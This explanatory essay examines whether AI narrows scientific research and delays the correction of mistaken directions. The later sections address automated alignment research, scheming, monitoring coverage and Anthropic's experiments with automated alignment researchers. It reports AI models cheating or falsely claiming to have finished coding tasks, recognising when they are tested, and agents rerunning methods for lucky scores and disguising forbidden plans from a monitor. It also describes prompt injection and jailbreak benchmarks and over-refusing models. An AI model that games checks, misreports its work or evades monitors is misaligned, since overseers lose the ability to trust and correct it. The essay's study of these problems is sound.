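Hao and colleagues measured the "knowledge extent" of a group of papers as the distance from the group's average position to its farthest paper. One unusual paper can change this measure a lot. If four papers lay on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 9, their average would be 3 and their extent 6. Moving the last paper from 9 to 5 would reduce the average to 2 and the extent to 3. Hao and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 AI papers in each field and did the same for other papers. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. They were also more concentrated on a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics.

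According to the abstract, AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63%. This figure compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't measure a change in science over time. Only seven or eight in every thousand papers in the dataset use AI, so their narrower range can't yet have narrowed the natural sciences by much. But the share of papers using AI is growing quickly, and the effect could grow with it.

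### Why narrowing can protect a shared mistake

Researchers in a narrow field may have correctly identified the most important problem, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work can help with replication. Narrowing does harm when researchers have chosen the wrong problem, or assume something false about the right one, because fewer people are then doing work that would reveal the mistake.

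Suppose 100 research groups share a false assumption, and each group has a 2% chance each year of choosing a question that would expose it. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If they use so many of the same datasets that their choices are equivalent to only 25 independent ones, the chance falls to about 40%.

Higher output has the opposite effect. If AI also lets every group study three questions a year, the field makes the equivalent of 75 independent choices and the chance recovers to 78%. On average, the field would then find its mistake only slightly later than before, but would have published more than three times as many papers based on that mistake. As in the clinic model, faster work can greatly increase the amount of work that needs correcting without bringing the correction much closer. Nobody knows how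 many independent choices a 4.63% smaller extent represents, so the Nature study can't show which effect is larger in practice.

Its findings about citations are arguably more worrying. Hao and colleagues found that papers citing the same earlier work cite one another 22% less often when that earlier work used AI. Two groups that build on the same paper without reading each other's work are less likely to notice that their results are incompatible.

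Scientists who ask AI for ideas may also get too few suggestions that an expected effect doesn't exist. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the puzzles behind recent preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review) and asked for hypotheses. Human authors had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model did this far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. For the clinic developers, such a hypothesis would be that a spreadsheet export makes no difference to how many missed appointments get a phone call.

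Reasoning models, however, proposed hypotheses as varied as the human authors' own. But when Bao and colleagues asked thousands of scientists which AI hypotheses they would pursue, the scientists preferred those that resembled their own work and seemed likely to be true. A tool that proposes varied hypotheses won't broaden a field if scientists keep choosing the familiar ones. Bao and colleagues also found that papers without any statement of a null result became more common after ChatGPT's release, though many other things changed in those years. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, co-wrote both this study and the one in Nature, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

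### Whether AI is the cause

Scientists who take up AI may have been more productive anyway. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published a paper using AI as an AI scientist, which gives prolific people more chances to qualify. If each paper had a random 0.75% chance of using AI, about 2% of scientists with three papers would count as AI scientists, compared with 20% of those with thirty. AI use would then be associated with high output even if it had no effect on it. AI scientists still had more output and citations when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. That eases this concern but doesn't rule out later differences, such as a move to a richer laboratory, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish the cause.

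It is also unclear whether using AI causes scientists to study a narrower range of topics. Of the explanations tested, the availability of data best accounted for which topics AI was used on, while funding priority and a topic's earlier impact had almost nothing to do with it. So AI papers may cluster because AI only works where there are plenty of data, and the scientists who wrote them might have studied the same topics without it. To find out, researchers would need to follow individual scientists and see whether they change topics after they start using AI.

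AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, created something close to an experiment by suddenly supplying structures for proteins that had none. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structures were already known. Here AI moved scientists towards neglected subjects, which fits the data explanation well because AlphaFold supplied missing data. Early-stage drug development on these proteins has not yet increased.

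Results from other studies differ partly because the studies measure different things. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields, also found AI-based work more concentrated in a few topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that almost 22% of AI publications ranked among the most novel in how they combined existing knowledge, compared with under 10% of other publications. However, AI publications were slightly less likely to introduce a new phrase. A field could produce many new combinations of old ideas without anyone questioning those ideas.

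The answer may also change as AI improves. The Nature study's evidence on language models is preliminary, and the most common methods it covered included principal component analysis, which statisticians used long before it was called AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which AI of limited ability draws scientists towards incremental work in familiar areas, while sufficiently capable AI draws them towards more novel research. If these models are right, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found could be a poor predictor of the effects of more capable AI.

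### Polished papers and busy reviewers

A mistaken line of research can still end if reviewers object to it. Several product managers complained that AI made weak ideas look well researched, and large-scale evidence now shows something similar in science. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints from three repositories. To detect language model use, they compared abstracts from before 2023 with GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, then looked for the same differences in word choice in later abstracts. After scientists began using language models, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to similar scientists who didn't.

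Those figures need the same caution, because the method dates a scientist's adoption of AI to the month of their first paper that shows signs of its use. Adoption therefore always coincides with a paper and is more likely to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't identified a cause.

Their finding about writing matters more for correction. Among papers written without AI, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Sophisticated prose can no longer serve as a rough sign of careful work, and Kusumegi and colleagues fear that reviewers will rely more on authors' reputations. That would make it harder for an outsider to challenge a field's assumptions.

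On the other hand, scientists who used AI cited newer and somewhat less-cited work, and more books. This wider reading could well expose them to objections that their own field ignores.

Reviewers also have more to read. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling, from 9,869, took eight years. On 1 October arXiv temporarily limited everyone to two new submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once, while it improves its procedures. It complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", and Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told reporters that a relatively small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time. Gault (2026) reports that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

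ArXiv's volunteer moderators decide whether a paper meets basic scholarly standards, so they would seldom catch a wrong framing. The delay means that readers who might catch it see the paper later. Peer reviewers, who do judge a paper's argument, face the same growth in volume, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes that the number of reviewers isn't keeping pace.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit of two papers a month ties the pace of published science to the hours volunteers can spare, even though someone with AI tools can now move from one question to the next in days. The limit can also delay criticism, since a researcher who has already posted two papers in a month must wait until the next month to post a critique of someone else's work. But without any limit, that critique would compete for attention with even more papers of little substance.

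AI could take over some of the criticism. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues collected about 31,000 new preprints in the first half of 2024, chose half at random, and sent those papers' authors an AI-written review. Because the choice was random, the study avoids the selection problems of the others. Authors who got a review posted 12.55% more revisions over the next month, but few authors revise that quickly, so this came to one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was clearest among early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries, who may get less criticism from colleagues.

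One unsolicited email is a weak test, and current models would write better reviews. The revisions also seem to have been at least as substantive as those in the other group. But the study counted revisions, and an author can revise a paper by adding a caveat, as the research agents did, without reconsidering its purpose.

### The paper that MIT disowned

One of the best-known early studies of whether AI speeds up discovery turned out to be unreliable. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics PhD student at MIT, described an AI tool that suggested recipes for new materials to 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. According to The Decoder, he reported that scientists with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

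Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that Toner-Rodgers first presented the work at MIT on 4 June 2024, to an audience that included the economist Daron Acemoglu. He posted the paper on arXiv that November, and someone cited it in testimony to Congress the same month. The European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service also referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

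The correction began with Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who thought the tool was too good for its supposed date. He also knew of only two American materials companies that employed so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Acemoglu and David Autor, another MIT economist who had championed the work. The two economists took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. On 16 May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

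MIT announced its conclusion about six months after the paper appeared online and more than eleven months after the first talk. Elkan had sent his email seven months after the talk, more than four months before the announcement. Toner-Rodgers was still presenting the work in March. He told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, but 3M and Corning both told the Journal that they had run no such experiment and given him no data.

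The paper's question was a good one and the problem was its evidence, so this wasn't a framing error. Nor does the case show that AI makes science less honest. It does give some idea of how long correction can take, even when a paper is famous and its claims are fairly easy to doubt. Fame probably helped, since it brought the paper to Elkan, who knew the industry. An obscure paper among the 40,363 that arXiv received in September 2026 might never reach someone with the knowledge to challenge it.

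A wrong framing would also have given him fewer clues. If a real company had supplied real data, and the number of new materials had been the wrong measure, he would have had no reason to ask why nobody was boasting about the tool.

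## Why wrong directions in alignment research may go undetected

Charles Elkan could doubt the MIT paper because he knew the materials industry. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, often have no such outsider to rely on, because many of their most important claims are about systems that don't exist yet. AI companies want research agents to do a growing share of this work, and if the agents follow a wrong direction, there may be no one like the clinic's receptionists to ignore the result.

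In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute make the most detailed argument for worrying about this. The plan they criticise works roughly as follows. Researchers start with an agent, Agent 0, that they have good reason to think isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Agent 0 helps them study Agent 1, Agent 1 helps them study Agent 2, and so on. Each time, they estimate the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, and use that agent if the probability is high enough.

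Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce alignment research that looks convincing, passes extensive human review and supports the wrong estimate. They set aside the possibility that an agent sabotages the research, and the possibility that nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe, in which case people would at least know they had failed.

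### Measuring a stand-in

Researchers cannot safely test directly whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it could, because they would have to give it a real opportunity to do so. They therefore rely on measurable proxies. They may look for lies in test conversations, examine a model's internal activity, or study a weaker model trained to misbehave. They then have to judge what the results imply about the system they want to use.

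Suppose a team trains a model until it tells no lies in 10,000 test conversations. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise when it is being tested, and another 90,000 conversations of the same kind won't show which. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish the models companies sell from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Even *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports successes on alignment benchmarks, describes its tests as "only proxies for deployment misalignment".

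Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear evaluation criteria, like proving a theorem, and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble because people judge them reliably. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down a rule for it. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks do cause trouble, because human judgement of them is also systematically flawed. If people reward an agent for work they approve of, and they consistently approve of the same kinds of mistakes, the agent learns to make those mistakes.

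Tasks of this kind include judging what a proxy shows and combining many uncertain results into one estimate. Steering a body of research is another, and it matters most for framing errors, though the paper mentions it only in a footnote. It means deciding which directions deserve effort and whether the work as a whole covers enough ground. Research that makes AI more capable is usually easier to steer, because a team that wants higher scores in mathematics can train a model, look at the score and try again.

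### Feedback that comes too late

Scientists have often judged research directions badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show why poor judgement hasn't stopped science. Researchers build on a mistaken idea, it eventually conflicts with something they observe, and they revise it. This process works well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

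An overly optimistic safety estimate may not conflict with observation until the system is in use. The clinic developers could wait for feedback because an unwanted export does little damage. But if the first sign that a safety estimate was wrong is a catastrophe, it doesn't matter how quickly anyone recognises the error.

Proxies can reveal some mistakes earlier, but researchers still have to correct a wrong assumption before somebody deploys the system, and AI can bring deployment forward. Using the clinic's figures, suppose a team would need eight weeks of experiments and eight of feedback and recognition to correct its assumption, and the next system is due in 26 weeks. The team would finish with ten weeks to spare. If AI made both the experiments and the development of the system four times faster but left feedback and recognition unchanged, correction would take ten weeks and the system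 would be ready in six and a half. The team would correct its assumption six weeks sooner than without AI, but three and a half weeks after the system was ready. In this example, delaying the system by four weeks would give the team enough time.

Alignment research differs from other sciences slightly less than this suggests, because misaligned systems can fail in small ways first. Pistillo and colleagues describe incidents this year in which agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies. These incidents gave developers real-world feedback to learn from without a catastrophe. But developers can't count on a warning from a system capable enough to behave well until misbehaving would succeed.

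### Why people may miss an agent's mistakes

Human researchers also make errors on fuzzy tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation would make matters worse, mainly because training hides errors. For example, an agent might make 100 kinds of mistake, of which reviewers can recognise 80. Training on the reviewers' verdicts may remove all 80. The agent would then be much better, but the reviewers couldn't recognise any of its remaining mistakes and might conclude that it makes none.

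Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. A person could fix this in seconds, but few people would make the mistake, so few reviewers would check for it. Later agents might rely on concepts that people can't understand, and then even a careful reviewer would have to take the conclusion on trust.

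Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models already misrepresent their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Both models are now old, and people caught the behavior. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers also noticed many of the flaws that the human graders did. There is good evidence that agents produce misleading research, but the claim that their errors will become invisible is mostly a prediction.

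The amount of work to check is a more immediate problem. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that this is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. The monitors look for harmful behaviour, so they aren't designed to flag a competent experiment on the wrong question. People at AI companies still set the high-level directions, which gives them a chance to catch such errors. But by Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

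People who know all this might trust agents' findings less. That would waste much of the agents' work, but it would not make anyone overconfident. It would also require companies to hold back a system even when thousands of apparently sound results indicate that it is safe.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every paper is correct, people can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each providing evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. All ten may rely on the same theory of how models behave, such as the persona selection model, according to which training mostly selects one of the many characters a model has learned to play. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

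An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that before reading the papers, researchers think there is a 20% chance that the new agent is a schemer. If the theory is right, each paper's test always clears a safe agent and clears a schemer half the time. A schemer would then pass ten independent tests with probability 1/1024, so after ten passes the chance that the agent is a schemer falls to about 0.02%.

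Now allow a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the tests would clear any agent. A schemer passes all ten with probability

0.9/1024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the agent is scheming is

(0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%,

about a hundred times higher. If agents then produce 90 more papers on the same theory, the figure barely moves, to 2.4%. One study that reduced the doubt about the theory from 10% to 1% would bring it down to about 0.3%. More research within a framing can't make up for doubt about the framing, however fast the research goes.

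The calculation is easy only because somebody has written down the shared assumption. Two papers that use the same technique could obviously both be wrong for the same reason, but agents with the same weights and training data may also share assumptions that none of them states. The dependence between papers can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once. Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust its choice.

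### Why visible progress attracts researchers

A field can also drift in a wrong direction without anyone misreading a result. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth tells a story about two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

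Neither of them has acted foolishly. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress, but nobody can easily measure whether his work will help people survive advanced AI. When this happens across a field, most researchers end up working on tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth adds that people also flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensor readings, sees nowhere to start, goes back to something easier, and justifies the choice afterwards.

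The story counts against the view that faster building exposes wrong goals sooner. Alice got quick, accurate feedback on whether she could make progress, but it led her away from what may have been the important problem. If AI makes experiments faster, Bob may have eight results to show his funders instead of two while Alice still has none. But AI might also give Alice the way to start that she lacked, as it did with mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

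Wentworth deliberately doesn't argue for his premise that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and he concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones. His story therefore explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that alignment research has. Experts who agree that alignment is unsolved still disagree about which directions are wrong. In the story, Bob works on debate, and Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to be a bottleneck. Bowkis and colleagues, however, count debate among the methods that might eventually help people judge fuzzy research.

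### Turning a worry into a question

David Africa, who graded the personas paper in Kirgis and colleagues' study, thinks the scarce skill is asking precise questions. Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) divides alignment research into four categories.

| Category | Example | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Almost full automation within 6 to 12 months |
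| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Continued improvement, with no obvious wall ahead |
| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a doubling of productivity, but no step change within 18 months |
| Conceptual and strategic judgement | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably the last to be automated |

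He thinks the main bottleneck is formalising ideas and judging which directions matter. An agent can suggest twenty definitions of deceptive alignment, but somebody has to decide which one captures the original worry. If they choose badly, agents can run flawless experiments on the wrong definition. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually invent the field's metrics too, and a flaw in a metric would affect all the work that tries to improve scores on it.

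Africa offers limited evidence. In three of the five research agendas he considered, the researchers said they hadn't found the right precise questions, and he describes the quantitative evidence on formalisation as "thin". Strategic judgement is also his team's main job, so he may be inclined to think it hard to replace.

One of his tentative forecasts already looks wrong. He thought AI might automate well-specified mathematical and theoretical work six to twelve months later than experimental machine learning, but about seven months after that forecast, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The result still fits his broader view fairly well, since people had already formalised the hypothesis.

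Africa also describes three developments that could prove him wrong. Better ways to check claims about alignment would help most, such as a tool that quickly derives testable predictions from a proposed definition. Formalisation would then become more like ordinary technical work. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks might also produce good judgement in general, since research taste may be a kind of search that experienced researchers do too quickly to notice and that a machine could learn. Finally, AI that explored diagrams and the insides of models interactively might bring a sudden jump in open-ended technical work. The first two would undermine his premise that hard-to-check, loosely specified tasks will resist automation even as models improve. Epoch's November results are weak evidence that this hasn't happened yet.

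### Whether experiments can earn trust

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, and consider neither ready. One is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, but people can't directly check whether it has. The other is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work that is otherwise too hard for them, for example by breaking it into smaller questions. Existing oversight methods, however, have no good way to recombine answers that depend on one another, as with the ten papers.

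The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about both. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research only has to make a number go up. What he calls normal science, such as biology, requires more interpretation, but people can check it with experiments or mathematics. Conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, can only be evaluated by thinking and arguing, which have a much weaker record. He classes most current alignment research as normal science, and thinks alignment researchers are unusually well placed because they can examine and alter the AI systems they study at computer speed.

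His main proposal is to automate the experimental work first and use it to find out when to trust AI on conceptual work. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the system to reach the same results. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. Or they could train a model on physics problems at difficulty level one, test it at level two, and use the results to predict how it will do at level three, where they can no longer mark the answers.

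These experiments would provide real evidence, and agents could run many of them. Deliberately misaligned models, for example, have shown researchers that their standard tests were inadequate. But people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Similarly, the string theory test would measure whether people can recover a known answer, but it would be weaker evidence of whether they would notice that they had asked the wrong question.

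Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely run the decisive test, and that a mistake in a safety case may leave no second chance, but he argues that researchers can still get useful evidence. Before handing a butcher's knife to an acquaintance called Bob, for example, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. This is a fair reply to the view that only a direct test counts, but it assumes that Bob hasn't faked his good behaviour. Carlsmith agrees that researchers would have to detect or prevent scheming before they could rely on such evidence. He also suspects that building the first trustworthy automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't check, so the hardest judgements could wait until people have its help.

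Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, doesn't think automated alignment research has to wait for progress on hard fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he admits that his team made little progress on these tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. But he thinks the research can go ahead because researchers can already measure progress in several areas. For instance, one AI system can try to provoke another into misbehaving while a separate model judges the result. He also expects people to be able to read and understand the work of an agent that is only as good as they are.

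One of his examples supports the optimists, because the researchers found a flaw in their own proxy and corrected it before release. Anthropic's team worried that Claude Opus 4.5 might behave well partly because it recognised tests. They traced much of this awareness to one set of training data and removed that data. The final model was less aware of tests and better behaved.

Leike suggests that agents with poor research taste could try many things, then people would filter the findings and have agents replicate the best ones. Replication would expose lucky results like those in Epoch's InnovationEval, but ten papers that share a false assumption could all replicate. He also notes that decisions of taste take up very little of researchers' time, though a few bad ones can waste all the rest. People may be able to read an agent's work, but judging by Anthropic's figures, they will probably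 read very little of it.

### Whether institutions could act on a warning

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is structural, because useful automation depends on building the capacity of institutions. The paper rejects what it calls the "big" claim, an assumption behind many plans to automate alignment. On this claim, AI's lack of ability is what limits alignment research, so the research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters infer that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

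This is compatible with Bowkis and colleagues' account of how errors escape notice, but it casts doubt on whether their remedy, agents that perform reliably on fuzzy tasks, would be enough. If such an agent reported that a company's whole approach to testing for scheming rests on a mistake, someone at the company would still have to understand the report, take it seriously and have the authority to delay a release. The people who first saw what was wrong with the FBI's Virtual Case File did not have that authority.

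Better institutions couldn't replace good judgement, since a company can act only on errors that somebody has noticed. An organisation may also need years to build up a group of independent reviewers and give them the power to stop a project. If the critical period lasts only 6 to 12 months, a company that waits for it to begin probably won't have these reviewers in place in time.

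## What experiments with automated alignment researchers show

In two studies published in 2026, Anthropic researchers let agents do alignment research and compared the results with people's. In both, the agents tried to raise a score, which avoids much of the danger that Bowkis and colleagues see in research whose errors nobody can detect. But people first had to choose what the score would measure, and they could have chosen wrongly.

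In the later and larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated alignment researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included sycophancy and deception, and they defined deception as a model stating, when pressured, something it privately knows to be false.

### How the agents worked

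In each run, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others, the automated researchers, worked in parallel on the same failure. Each researcher chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate program scored it, and the result went onto a leaderboard that all five could read. They repeated this for up to 48 hours, and most runs produced 150 to 220 methods.

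Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores b on a benchmark, the trained one scores x, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed

(x − b)/(1 − b)

of the gap. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of it. A method's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 give the cube root of 0.1, or about 0.46, while 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give zero, so an agent can't win by improving on only some of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

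The researchers withheld one further benchmark for each failure from the agents. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke another into misbehaving.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the audits found less misbehaviour in almost every case.

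The trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten runs, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check for damage could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it rules out a large decline but not a smaller one.

### The comparison with people

Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training, and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

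Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. This was a severe handicap under the scoring rule, which gave zero to an idea that worked well on two benchmarks but did nothing on the third. Every human idea for reward hacking and for social bias scored zero, so the agents only had to score above zero to beat them on those two failures. On the four failures where a human idea passed the damage check and scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat it.

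The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefits from luck, like the reruns in Epoch's InnovationEval. If scores had a standard deviation of two points, luck would add about five points. That is far too little to explain the result on jailbreaks, but it could matter where the two sides' scores were close.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also describes a smaller trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This time Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Opus model's score on the Petri audit itself, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

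### Choosing a method and choosing a target

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when a person gives them an idea to start from. They started 30 runs from a human idea, telling the agents to try it faithfully first and then change or abandon it as they saw fit. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

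One likely reason is that the agents already had most of the ideas that people could give them. Both sets of runs began with the same kind of literature survey. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. In another test, on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents explored more widely at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

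These results concern how agents choose a method for a target that people have already chosen. People picked the ten failures, defined each as a specific behaviour, and selected small models with plenty of room to improve. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. The agents' instructions also included a one-line hint about what would raise the score on each benchmark. If the clinic developers had given five agents the spreadsheet export and a way to time it, the agents might have found the fastest possible export without any advice. The developers could then truthfully have said that the agents needed no human direction, even though the developers had chosen the export as the target.

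The hidden benchmarks don't solve this problem, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ones that test the same mechanism as the visible ones. They distinguish lying under pressure from lying on instruction, and they tested only the first. This is a sensible way to find out whether a fix for one kind of lying works in new situations, but it can't show whether that kind was the most worth fixing.

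Chen and colleagues describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the methods the agents find. In the original paper, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. A retitled version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, refers more carefully to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which fallible people still have to specify.

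Agents can also go wrong when they choose what to measure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a task that called for a prediction error. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, instead measured how much more often larger firms adopt digital tools than smaller ones. It did the statistics cleanly and honestly, and corrected one of its own assumptions about sample sizes, but nothing it calculated could have answered the question.

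### What happened when the target was too narrow

The most direct evidence about framing comes from an experiment in the appendix. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had never seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse than before training on the other (−11.9%).

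With the full set of benchmarks, the best method for prompt injection closed 79%. A supervisor who saw only the two leaderboards would have had little reason to suspect that one team had largely solved the problem while the other had learned the quirks of a test.

They then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each working on a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but its average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero, so the large number of methods did not make up for the narrow target.

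Models could also score well on the narrow targets by refusing everything. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for excessive refusals had closed far more of the gap than the ones they accepted (95% against 43% on one benchmark). One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests. The same thing happened when agents worked on ten failures at once in a much larger model. The highest-scoring attempt got 48 points but refused too many harmless requests, while the best acceptable one got 21.6. People had foreseen this problem and installed a check for it, which kept the agents from delivering an unhelpful model.

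Even a good set of benchmarks may stop being a useful guide after a while. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top apparently improved safety very little. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and present the pattern as an open question. If it holds up, agents can spend much of a run improving their benchmark scores with little further gain in safety.

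These experiments give some reason for optimism. Broadening the target to several benchmarks largely fixed the problem, and the agents work so quickly that the researchers could find out a single benchmark was inadequate by trying it. But the researchers had to think of making that comparison, and the agents working on the narrow benchmarks had no way to make it themselves.

### Agents that exploited a bad score

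A second model checked the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor (some cases fell into more than one category). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

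One of the agents that reran its method described the process as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It had noticed that a higher score would no longer mean a better model, which a supervisor would want to know, but it responded by rerunning the method more times.

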